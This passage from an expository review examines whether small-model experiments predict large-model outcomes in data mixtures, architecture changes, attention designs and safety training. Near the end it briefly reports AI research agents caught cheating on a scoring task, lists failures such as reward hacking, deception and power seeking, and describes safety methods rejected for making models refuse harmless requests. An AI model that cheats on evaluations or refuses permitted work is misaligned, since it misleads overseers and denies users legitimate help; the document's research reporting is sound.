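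Still, a developer may lose little by ignoring these shifts. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), a formula that adds the effects of mixture and model size separately predicted the losses of language models more accurately than formulas in which the two interact. Under the simpler formula, the same mixture is best at every size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion, though this only doubled the model's size. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxies become inaccurate for difficult skills such as mathematics and code because they train too little, which is consistent with the poor predictions for mathematics in DataDecide.

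### Equal loss no longer means equal ability

Two architectures trained on the same text often have similar abilities at the same loss, as pre-norm and post-norm Transformers did, though the convolutional models were an exception. This rough rule fails when the training data differs. A model trained on more code will predict code better and novels worse, so its loss depends on which text the developer holds out for evaluation.

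*Domain2Vec* (2025) trained models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on six mixtures of web text and a collection of factual documents. On any one validation set, the mixtures ranked in nearly the same order at both model sizes, but the order changed a great deal from one validation set to another.

The winner can even depend on how the results are averaged. After training on 3 billion tokens, the AutoScale mixture had an average perplexity of 21.1 across seven kinds of text and the RegMix mixture had 21.7, which Kang and colleagues count as a win for AutoScale. But RegMix had the lower average loss, 2.93 compared with 2.95. AutoScale did better on books, Wikipedia and C4, and RegMix did better on the other four. Averaging perplexities gives more weight to text that is hard to predict, which favors AutoScale here.

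Developers can try to predict abilities from many losses at once. Li and colleagues did this for 14 benchmarks, but needed more than 200 validation sets to do it accurately. Chen and colleagues instead measure the probability of the correct answer directly on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense. They weight all tasks equally, so a developer who cares mainly about code could reasonably choose a different mixture from the same small runs.

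## Modifications that fail only in larger runs: unstable training and lost abilities

Some changes do well in small runs but cause large runs to fail. Others allow smooth training but leave the large model without an ability that nobody tested in the small one. A developer who extrapolates a loss curve from small runs can miss both problems, because a smooth curve doesn't show that a larger run will fail, and the loss of a skill may barely affect the average loss.

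*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference on how well published changes to the Transformer hold up. The team tested more than 40 changes to a model with 223 million parameters, training each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuning it on language understanding, summarization and factual questions. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement, although their inventors had reported gains. The ones that helped were mostly small changes such as gated activations, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or changes from people who used the same codebase. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures, since the team contacted 12 of the inventors and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right.

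### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer modifications and larger models. They count 20 modifications, including the unmodified baseline, a Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters similar to Meta's Llama models. They trained every version on 23 billion tokens with AdamW and a peak learning rate of 0.0003, then scored it by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Over three seeds, the baseline averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

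Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, and six scored more than two below. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive by luck alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Of the gains, only those from Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softpick subtracts 1/n from each weight, where n is the number of tokens, and sets any negative results to zero. HybridNorm uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward sublayer.

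The table gives the difference from the baseline, in percentage points, for the 12 changes that Zhao and colleagues also tried at 3 billion parameters.

| Modification | What it does | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | drops low attention weights | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | mixes pre-norm and post-norm | +0.67 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | normalizes the inputs to attention scores | +0.53 | +1.39 |
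| Sandwich Norm | normalizes before and after each sublayer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | squares the activation | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | lets some heads mask tokens for others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | adds a different gated activation | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| HyperConnections | adds a second path between layers | −2.03 | diverged |
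| AttnRes | learns how to mix the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | rescales attention scores by text length | −6.21 | diverged |
| Sigmoid Attention | replaces softmax | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The evidence for the two surviving gains is weaker than the correction suggests. The calculation treats the spread between seeds as known, but that spread was estimated from only three runs. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. Even before any correction, a t-test that allows for this gives about an 11% chance that another baseline run would land as far from the average as HybridNorm did. Softpick has better support, because all three of its seeds beat all three baseline seeds. Zhao and colleagues' own t-test gives it a p-value of 0.0053, which is still above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The losses of 6 and 16 points are far too large for noise to explain.

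HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds. Each run stopped producing valid numbers between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked. Gradients jumped beforehand in only one of the three. A developer who picked HybridNorm from the smaller runs would have discovered this failure early. HyperConnections failed later, at step 18,300, more than 40% of the way through, but it had already done badly at the smaller size.

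The nine changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters all had effects in the same direction as in the smaller runs. Among the seven that improved results, the average gain rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points. All seven gains are measured against a single baseline run, so they would all be inflated if that run scored low by chance. But if scores varied between seeds as much as they did at 1.2 billion parameters, the baseline would have to be more than three standard deviations below average to explain the whole increase.

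The smaller runs put only 7 of the 21 pairs of improvers in the same order as the larger runs. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 (the scores in their table give −0.43), but with seven changes neither figure is clearly different from zero. Six of the seven were within 0.3 points of one another at 1.2 billion parameters, so their order there was mostly noise. QK-Norm with GeGLU barely beat the best baseline run at the smaller size but came first at the larger one. The top three at 3 billion parameters all include QK-Norm, which stabilizes training, so its benefit may grow with size. Zhao and colleagues also kept the number of tokens fixed, so the larger models had about 8 tokens per parameter instead of 19. This could also have affected the order.

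### What a shared recipe can show

Neither study tuned the training settings for each change. Zhao and colleagues argue that doing so would bring back the unequal effort they were trying to remove. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work under many settings, and that if bad settings were the main problem, at least a few methods should have happened to work well with the settings used. They did tune one design, the Universal Transformer. Of 25 configurations, only two improved on the original result. The better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard Transformer's 2.182.

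Developers can use these results to judge whether a change is likely to help when added to an existing recipe. The results are less useful to developers willing to retune the recipe for the change. The argument about luck is also weaker than it seems, because the shared settings came from recipes that suited the standard Transformer and so gave the baseline an advantage.

The learning rate is a particular concern at 3 billion parameters because Zhao and colleagues kept it at 0.0003. The larger model is 1.5 times as wide, so the usual rule for AdamW would have lowered the rate by a third, to 0.0002. HybridNorm might have trained without trouble at that rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a different recipe could have stabilized the runs that diverged, but they didn't try one.

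AttnRes is another reason to be careful with the negative results. It lost more than 6 points at both sizes, yet Moonshot AI used it in Kimi K3, a much larger mixture-of-experts model released in 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company says that this and several other changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K3's predecessor. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of AttnRes, but Moonshot AI is unlikely to have kept a component that lowered its model's scores by 6 points. The difference could come from the model's size, its experts or its training settings. The test of HyperConnections was even less complete, because Zhao and colleagues implemented only part of the published method.

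### Why larger models become unstable

Teams that train large models often report failures that never appeared in small runs with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two of these failures in detail in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*.

One begins in attention. Each token i produces a list of d_h numbers called a query, qᵢ, and each token j produces a list called a key, kⱼ. The score for how strongly i should attend to j, called an attention logit, is

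z_ij = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_h

Softmax turns logits into attention weights by exponentiating them, so a token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. The logits come from multiplying queries by keys, which both depend on trained parameters. If queries and keys both grow by 10%, the logits grow by 21%. Once the logits are very large, each token gives nearly all its weight to a single token, and training can fail. Dehghani and colleagues had this problem with an image model of 22 billion parameters and solved it with QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys before multiplying them.

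The other failure begins at the output. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score yᵢ, which the model converts into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ e^(yⱼ)

Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't stop all the scores from drifting downward together. Late in training, they can become so negative that the run diverges. To counter this, Google trained its PaLM language model with *z-loss*, an extra penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² that keeps Z, the sum of the exponentiated scores, close to 1.

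Depth can also make training unstable, because small effects multiply from layer to layer. If each layer amplified the variation in its input by 10%, 24 layers would amplify it about 10-fold and 28 layers about 14-fold. Zhao and colleagues attribute HybridNorm's failure to this kind of growth, since their larger model had 28 layers instead of 24 and post-norm is known to be fragile in deep models. This is plausible, but they tracked only the gradients, which looked normal until just before the failure. Three failures in the same short window are unlikely to be bad luck, but they don't show whether the cause was the extra depth or a learning rate that was too high for the extra width.

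### Reproducing the failures in small models

Wortsman and colleagues found that they could cause both of the failures they studied in small models by raising the learning rate. They trained Transformers with a few million to several billion parameters at seven peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3. To summarize the results for each size, they define *learning-rate sensitivity* as the average over all the rates of

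min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*

where ℓ(η) is the final loss with learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best final loss at any rate. A model that trains well at every rate has a sensitivity near zero. The cap at ℓ₀ stops one exploding run from dominating the average.

Without QK-Norm, the learning rate at which training broke down got lower as the models grew. A developer who uses one learning rate at every size will see nothing wrong until the model is so large that this limit falls below the chosen rate. Testing higher rates in a small model reveals the limit earlier. The remedies also worked at small scale. With QK-Norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Z-loss stopped the output scores from drifting, a problem that had appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1.

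They then predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged, so they measured this logit early in training at several smaller model sizes, fitted a curve, and extended it to 4.8 billion parameters. The curve crossed 10,000 at that learning rate. They trained the model without QK-Norm, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. To check whether large logits were themselves harmful, they forced a model with 10 million parameters to have them. Its loss began to worsen at logits of around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

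The same approach turned up a less obvious problem in AdamW. The optimizer divides each averaged gradient by √v + ε, where √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is normally 10⁻⁸. In a small model trained at an ordinary learning rate, ε is too small to matter, so the problem doesn't show up. But gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and once √v falls to 10⁻⁸, ε halves the update. At 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

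These experiments cover runs that diverge slowly, not sudden spikes in the loss, from which training often recovers. Sensitivity rose faster when the models got deeper than when they got wider, so a wide, shallow proxy could make a deep target look safer than it is. Wortsman and colleagues also found a small rank reversal without any run failing. Dividing attention logits by d_h instead of √d_h lowered the loss slightly in their smallest model and raised it slightly in their largest.

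### Parallel layers in PaLM

Small runs can also lead a developer to reject a change that would do no harm in the target run. In a standard pre-norm Transformer layer, the feed-forward sublayer works on the result of the attention sublayer. Parallel layers feed the same input to both and add up the results:

standard: h = x + Attn(Norm(x)), then y = h + FF(Norm(h))

parallel: y = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + FF(Norm(x))

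When a model is split across many chips, the parallel version needs half as many rounds of communication. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) cites an earlier project in which parallel layers made training 15% faster, with similar loss early in training. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) reported that parallel layers slightly reduced quality in a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters but not in one with 62 billion. They then used parallel layers in the full 540-billion-parameter model.

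A team that tested only the 8-billion-parameter model and looked only at quality might have given up the extra speed. Converting the speed into an equivalent reduction in loss would have helped them decide. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 15% more compute lowers the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter by about 0.008 nat, so any smaller increase in loss would have been worth accepting. The difference between the results at 8 and 62 billion parameters could also be noise, since the reported drop in quality was small.

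*Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) offers a reason why the change does so little harm. The attention sublayer's output is small compared with its input x, so the feed-forward sublayer receives nearly the same input whether the two sublayers run in sequence or in parallel. This doesn't explain why the harm would disappear in larger models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) also found no measurable harm from parallel layers.

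### When the loss hides a missing ability

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Sigmoid Attention trained without trouble at both sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, its validation loss was 2.547, only 2.4% above the baseline's 2.489, but it scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, training the baseline with about 40% less compute would raise its loss by roughly the same amount. That cut should lower the baseline's benchmark score by about one point, since the 3-billion-parameter baseline, with 2.5 times the compute, scored only 1.6 points higher.

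The largest drop on any single test was on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. The missing word often appears earlier in the passage, so the model has to find that token and copy it. The version of Sigmoid Attention that Zhao and colleagues used makes this very difficult. It passes each logit through a function that ranges from 0 to 1, then divides by the text length of 1,024, so no token can get a weight above 1/1,024. Softmax can give one token nearly all the weight. The result is good evidence against this formula, but not against every way of replacing softmax. The drops reported for individual tests also add up to at most 11 of the 16 points, so the published details are incomplete.

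A defect like this can have little effect on average loss because few tokens depend on exact recall. If 2% of tokens did, and the loss on each rose by 3 nats, the average would rise by only 0.06 nat, about the difference seen here. SSMax shows the same pattern, with a loss 3.0% higher and a score 6 points lower. AttnRes's score fell by about as much, but its loss rose by 13%, so a developer comparing losses would have rejected it anyway.

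In a similar case in 2021, Narang and colleagues found that transparent attention, which gives later parts of the network direct access to earlier layers, raised the loss by 2% and cut the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 54.3. It did as well as the standard Transformer when they trained it directly on translation. Lourie and colleagues could rely on loss to compare pre-norm and post-norm, which both leave attention intact. Relying on loss is riskier for changes that limit which tokens a model can look up.

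### Benchmark scores that don't follow a trend

Testing abilities directly avoids this problem, but the scores of small models are often a poor guide to those of large ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted benchmark scores with

y = a·e^(cL) + b

where L is the validation loss and a, b and c are constants for each task. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed low until a sudden improvement. Tasks with a sudden improvement are especially misleading for comparing designs. Two small models that both score at chance look equally good, even if only one of them would learn the task at a larger size.

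The 39% figure depends partly on how the tasks are formatted and which models are tested. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the earlier study with DataDecide, which shares ten tasks with it. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, perhaps because the two offered different numbers of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, apparently because the models' losses were too close together, but it did show a trend across the wider range of losses in the earlier study. A developer can therefore make some tasks more predictable by changing the question format or testing models with a wider range of losses.

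### Cheaper attention at MiniMax and Moonshot AI

Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. *Linear attention* instead compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, so the computation per token stays constant but the model can lose details. A hybrid model uses linear attention in some layers and full attention in the rest. The Chinese company MiniMax built its MiniMax-Text-01 model this way, then returned to full attention in every layer for MiniMax-M2, which has 230 billion parameters.

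Sun, who led the pretraining of M2, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* MiniMax's small hybrids had matched full attention on MMLU, the reasoning collection BBH, the mathematics test MATH and the long-text test LongBench. At larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several pieces of information in sequence. The team designed new small-scale tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But they didn't know whether those tests would predict performance in a larger model, and Sun suspected that the hybrid had other weaknesses they hadn't found.

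Model size and test difficulty changed together, so the ability may not have disappeared because of scale. The small models took general tests that leading models have since nearly maxed out, while the deficits appeared on harder tasks. Sun gives no scores and doesn't report how the small hybrids did on the harder tasks. The small hybrids may already have been worse at multi-hop reasoning, with no test that would have shown it. Running the same multi-hop test on hybrid and full-attention models at both sizes would separate the two explanations.

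*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, does give numbers for a different kind of hybrid. MiniMax tried replacing some of the full attention in M2 with *sliding-window attention*, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The table gives scores after pretraining, except for the last two rows, which come from fine-tuned models.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
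|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (out of English) | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Both designs are the same size here, and whether they look equal depends entirely on the test. A team that checked only MMLU, MATH and the shorter texts would have concluded that the hybrid performed as well as full attention. This makes it more plausible that the earlier hybrid's deficits also appeared because the tests were harder, though linear and sliding-window attention lose information in different ways. After fine-tuning, the hybrid still beat full attention on the retail version of the customer-service test, scoring 67.5 against 62.3.

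The comparison may also understate how well sliding windows can work. MiniMax converted a model that had started training with full attention, then trained it for hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. According to Sun, the results were poor because the attention heads that find distant information form early in pretraining and hardly adjust afterwards. A model that used sliding windows from the start might learn to route such information through its remaining full-attention layers.

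Moonshot AI reached the opposite conclusion about linear attention at almost the same time. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to train a full-attention model and a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. In the headline comparison, the hybrid scored 51.0 and the full-attention model scored 47.2. The two companies' results needn't conflict, because they used different kinds of linear attention. *Kimi Linear* acknowledges that earlier versions did worse than full attention even on short texts, and attributes the improvement to better control over what the fixed-size summary keeps and overwrites. Moonshot AI has since used the design in a much larger model, Kimi K3, where 69 of the 93 layers use this linear attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. This shows that the hybrid can work in a leading model,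 but not that it beats full attention there.

By mid-2026 MiniMax had also moved away from full attention, this time to *sparse attention* rather than back to linear attention. Its M3 model, which has about 428 billion parameters, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). The model keeps every earlier token, gives each a quick relevance score, and applies ordinary attention only to the blocks with the highest scores. It can therefore still look up a distant detail exactly if the scoring selects the right block.

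MiniMax says that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in its tests. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports one of these comparisons, using models with 109 billion parameters. The sparse version did as well on most benchmarks and needed 28.4 times less computation for attention on texts of a million tokens. It was still worse at retrieving information from long texts, the same weakness that MiniMax had found with sliding windows. The model in that comparison was a quarter the size of M3, so the size of the gap in M3 is uncertain.

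## Safety training methods whose cost or benefit changes with model size

MiniMax judged each attention design by what the model could still do. Developers judge safety training that way too, but they also need to know whether it makes the model safer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the alignment tax on a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers, as

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

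J is the score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. If the score doesn't fall, the tax is zero. Both the tax and the safety benefit can change with model size, so a developer who relies on tests of a small model can misjudge either.

### Human feedback in models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters

The clearest early case comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two responses at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one. In other conversations they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. From these choices, a preference model learned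 to give each response a score r, so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is

P(A > B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then answered about 500,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

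Bai and colleagues compared each model before and after this training on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the training lowered the average accuracy of the smaller models but raised it at 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt contained examples, the two largest models did about as well as before. Among models that had first been trained on Python code, the training also made the small ones worse at programming problems and the large ones better.

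The results without worked examples show a rank reversal, though the gain at the largest model size was modest. Part of that gain may come from better understanding what the question asks for, since the original model can get the same information from worked examples. On the programming test, Bai and colleagues found that a good prompt improved the original code model slightly more than human feedback did.

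A team with only the smaller models would have seen scores fall on a wide range of tests. It could reasonably have concluded that training on human feedback makes models less capable, and either dropped the method or accepted the loss for the sake of safety. It would probably also have underestimated the benefit, because on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the training helped the large models and the improvement grew with size. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

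Size may not explain the whole difference. Almost all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model had to score responses from small models that were unlike its training data. The small models were also harder to train stably. A team with only small models would have collected feedback on its own models' responses, and its alignment tax might have been lower.

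Another experiment avoids this problem because preference models of every size were given the same text. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness examples ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter preference model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Larger models seem better at learning both goals at once. Bai and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models forget less when they learn something new. Four months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had reported that modest alignment interventions helped larger models more and did not compromise their performance.

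### How the safety data changes the tax

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that the loss of reasoning ability from safety training also depends on the safety data. It examined reasoning models that had become less safe while learning to reason. Further safety training restored their safety but lowered their reasoning scores. Training on the DirectRefusal dataset restored more safety than training on SafeChain, but it also lowered accuracy more.

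*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduced the loss of reasoning ability from safety training in a 7-billion-parameter model by adapting the safety examples to the model's own way of answering. With one dataset, the model trained on adapted examples kept its reasoning ability, and 4.8% of its answers on a safety test were harmful, compared with 17.1% after training on the original examples. Adding more of the original examples moved the model further from its original behavior and lowered its reasoning scores.

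This makes it more plausible that mismatched feedback caused part of the tax on Anthropic's small models. A developer who uses the same safety data at every model size changes both the size and how well the data suits the model.

### Eight post-training algorithms at up to four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight of the dozens of algorithms available for training a model on preferences or rewards, using about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The study measured mathematics and general abilities, not safety, so it can show whether small runs rank these algorithms correctly, but not how much any of them improves safety.

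Li trained the models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the solutions supplied with the problems. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO train it on better and worse answers that the models generated. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are reinforcement learning methods, which reward the model for correct answers among those it generates during training. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The first four columns count only answers in the required format, while the last accepts any format.

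| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
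| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – | – |

Five algorithms have results at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Nine of the ten pairs of algorithms change order between the two sizes, so the smaller runs have a decision accuracy of 10%, far worse than guessing. SimPO goes from 15.7 points behind SFT at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.4 points ahead at 7 billion.

Much of this comes from formatting. When answers in any format are accepted, SimPO drops to fourth place at 7 billion parameters, and its lead over SFT shrinks to 0.7 points, which is less than the sampling error on 1,319 test problems. Six of the ten pairs still reverse when both sizes are scored this way. SFT still falls from first to last, from 5.8 points ahead of DPO to 4.7 behind. One plausible reason is that the supplied solutions teach a weak model something new but are no better than what a 7-billion-parameter model already writes.

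At 3 billion parameters, whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. In the original runs, SFT raised the score from 10.7% to 18.0% when format counted toward the score, but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% when it didn't.

SimPO's poor results in small models may also reflect bad tuning. DPO and SimPO minimize

DPO: −log σ(β·[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

SimPO: −log σ(β·[(log π(w))/|w| − (log π(l))/|l|] − γ)

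Here w is the better answer, l is the worse one, and |w| and |l| are their lengths in tokens. π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO averages them. Li set β to 0.1 for both, so in a 100-token answer the same change per token counts 100 times as much under DPO. With γ at 0.5, SimPO reaches its target margin only if the better answer's average log-probability per token is at least 5 nats higher than the worse answer's, a factor of about 150 in probability. The same β therefore has a different effect in the two algorithms, as the same learning rate does in AdamW and Muon.

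The study doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds at 7 billion parameters, because a bug kept the seed from reaching the code that orders the training data and made repeated runs of most algorithms identical. Li fixed this for the smaller models, and two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters then scored 16.5% and 12.4%. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at the largest size could easily be noise, but the 25-point swing between SimPO and SFT is too large to be noise.

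Li also switched to LoRA for the largest models, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the parameters. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li tried both kinds of training at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. However, the SimPO model solved exactly 91 problems with either kind, and the SFT model solved 238 both with LoRA and in the original full run. Such exact matches are odd, so the check is less convincing than it looks. LoRA also usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, but Li used the same one for both.

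The choice of task also matters. On the harder MATH test, five algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another, again less than the sampling error. On three tests of general reasoning, every algorithm tested at 1.5 or 7 billion parameters left the average score within 0.6 points of the untrained model's. Training on mathematics problems therefore barely affected general ability, but training a model to refuse harmful requests could affect it differently.

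SGRPO trailed SFT slightly at 0.5 billion parameters but led by 3.6 points at 1.5 billion. Li attributes this reversal to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own successes. A trial of a safety training method could similarly fail on a small model that rarely shows the behavior the method rewards.

### A method that did not help Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic has tested whether safety methods found by AI agents in small models also work in larger ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

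PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the same student gets when trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary published in April 2026, reports that the most effective method, with a PGR of 0.97, brought no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. According to the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the company tried a different method, EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the full report is right, Anthropic never tried the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4.

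EM posterior corrects the weak teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first prompts the untrained student to pick the better of two responses, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders, and records how strongly the student's output favors one. It then estimates how the teacher's error rate varies with the teacher's confidence and with whether the two models pick the same response. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's and student's predictions into a probability for each label. The student trains on these probabilities, and its new predictions help to correct the labels again.

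On Sonnet 4, this raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues trace the failure to the first step, where the untrained model's preferences on Anthropic's own comparison data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this happened because they made the model choose between A and B immediately instead of letting it reason first.

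The same weakness had also appeared when model size stayed the same. The agents' best method, found on chat data, also worked on mathematics (0.94) and programming (0.47). Their second method worked on mathematics but made programming results worse. Like EM posterior, it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code.

The small-scale scores were probably also too high. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the best score from hundreds of hours of attempts partly reflects luck, even after Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught cheating. The search may have missed good methods as well. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with these small models, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues think these approaches might work in more capable ones.

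### Ten methods that worked in larger open models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a more successful test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, each in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Every method had to train the model in about 30 minutes on one GPU. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on MMLU, GSM8K or an instruction-following test.

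For each failure, the researchers then reran one of the leading methods on a larger model. The table shows how far the best method closed the gap between the small model's original safety score and a perfect score.

| Failure | Small model | Gap closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
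| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |

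The methods improved safety in the larger models too, on benchmarks the agents had never seen. They also generally improved it in Petri, an automated audit designed to draw out bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The comparison between model sizes covers only safety scores, so it doesn't show whether the alignment tax changed.

Two separate experiments give some idea of how much safety training reduces the usefulness of larger models. Agents spent a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one. The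 four highest-scoring methods on the larger model also damaged its arithmetic. The two models belong to different families and started from different scores, so comparing them can't show how the loss of usefulness changes with size.

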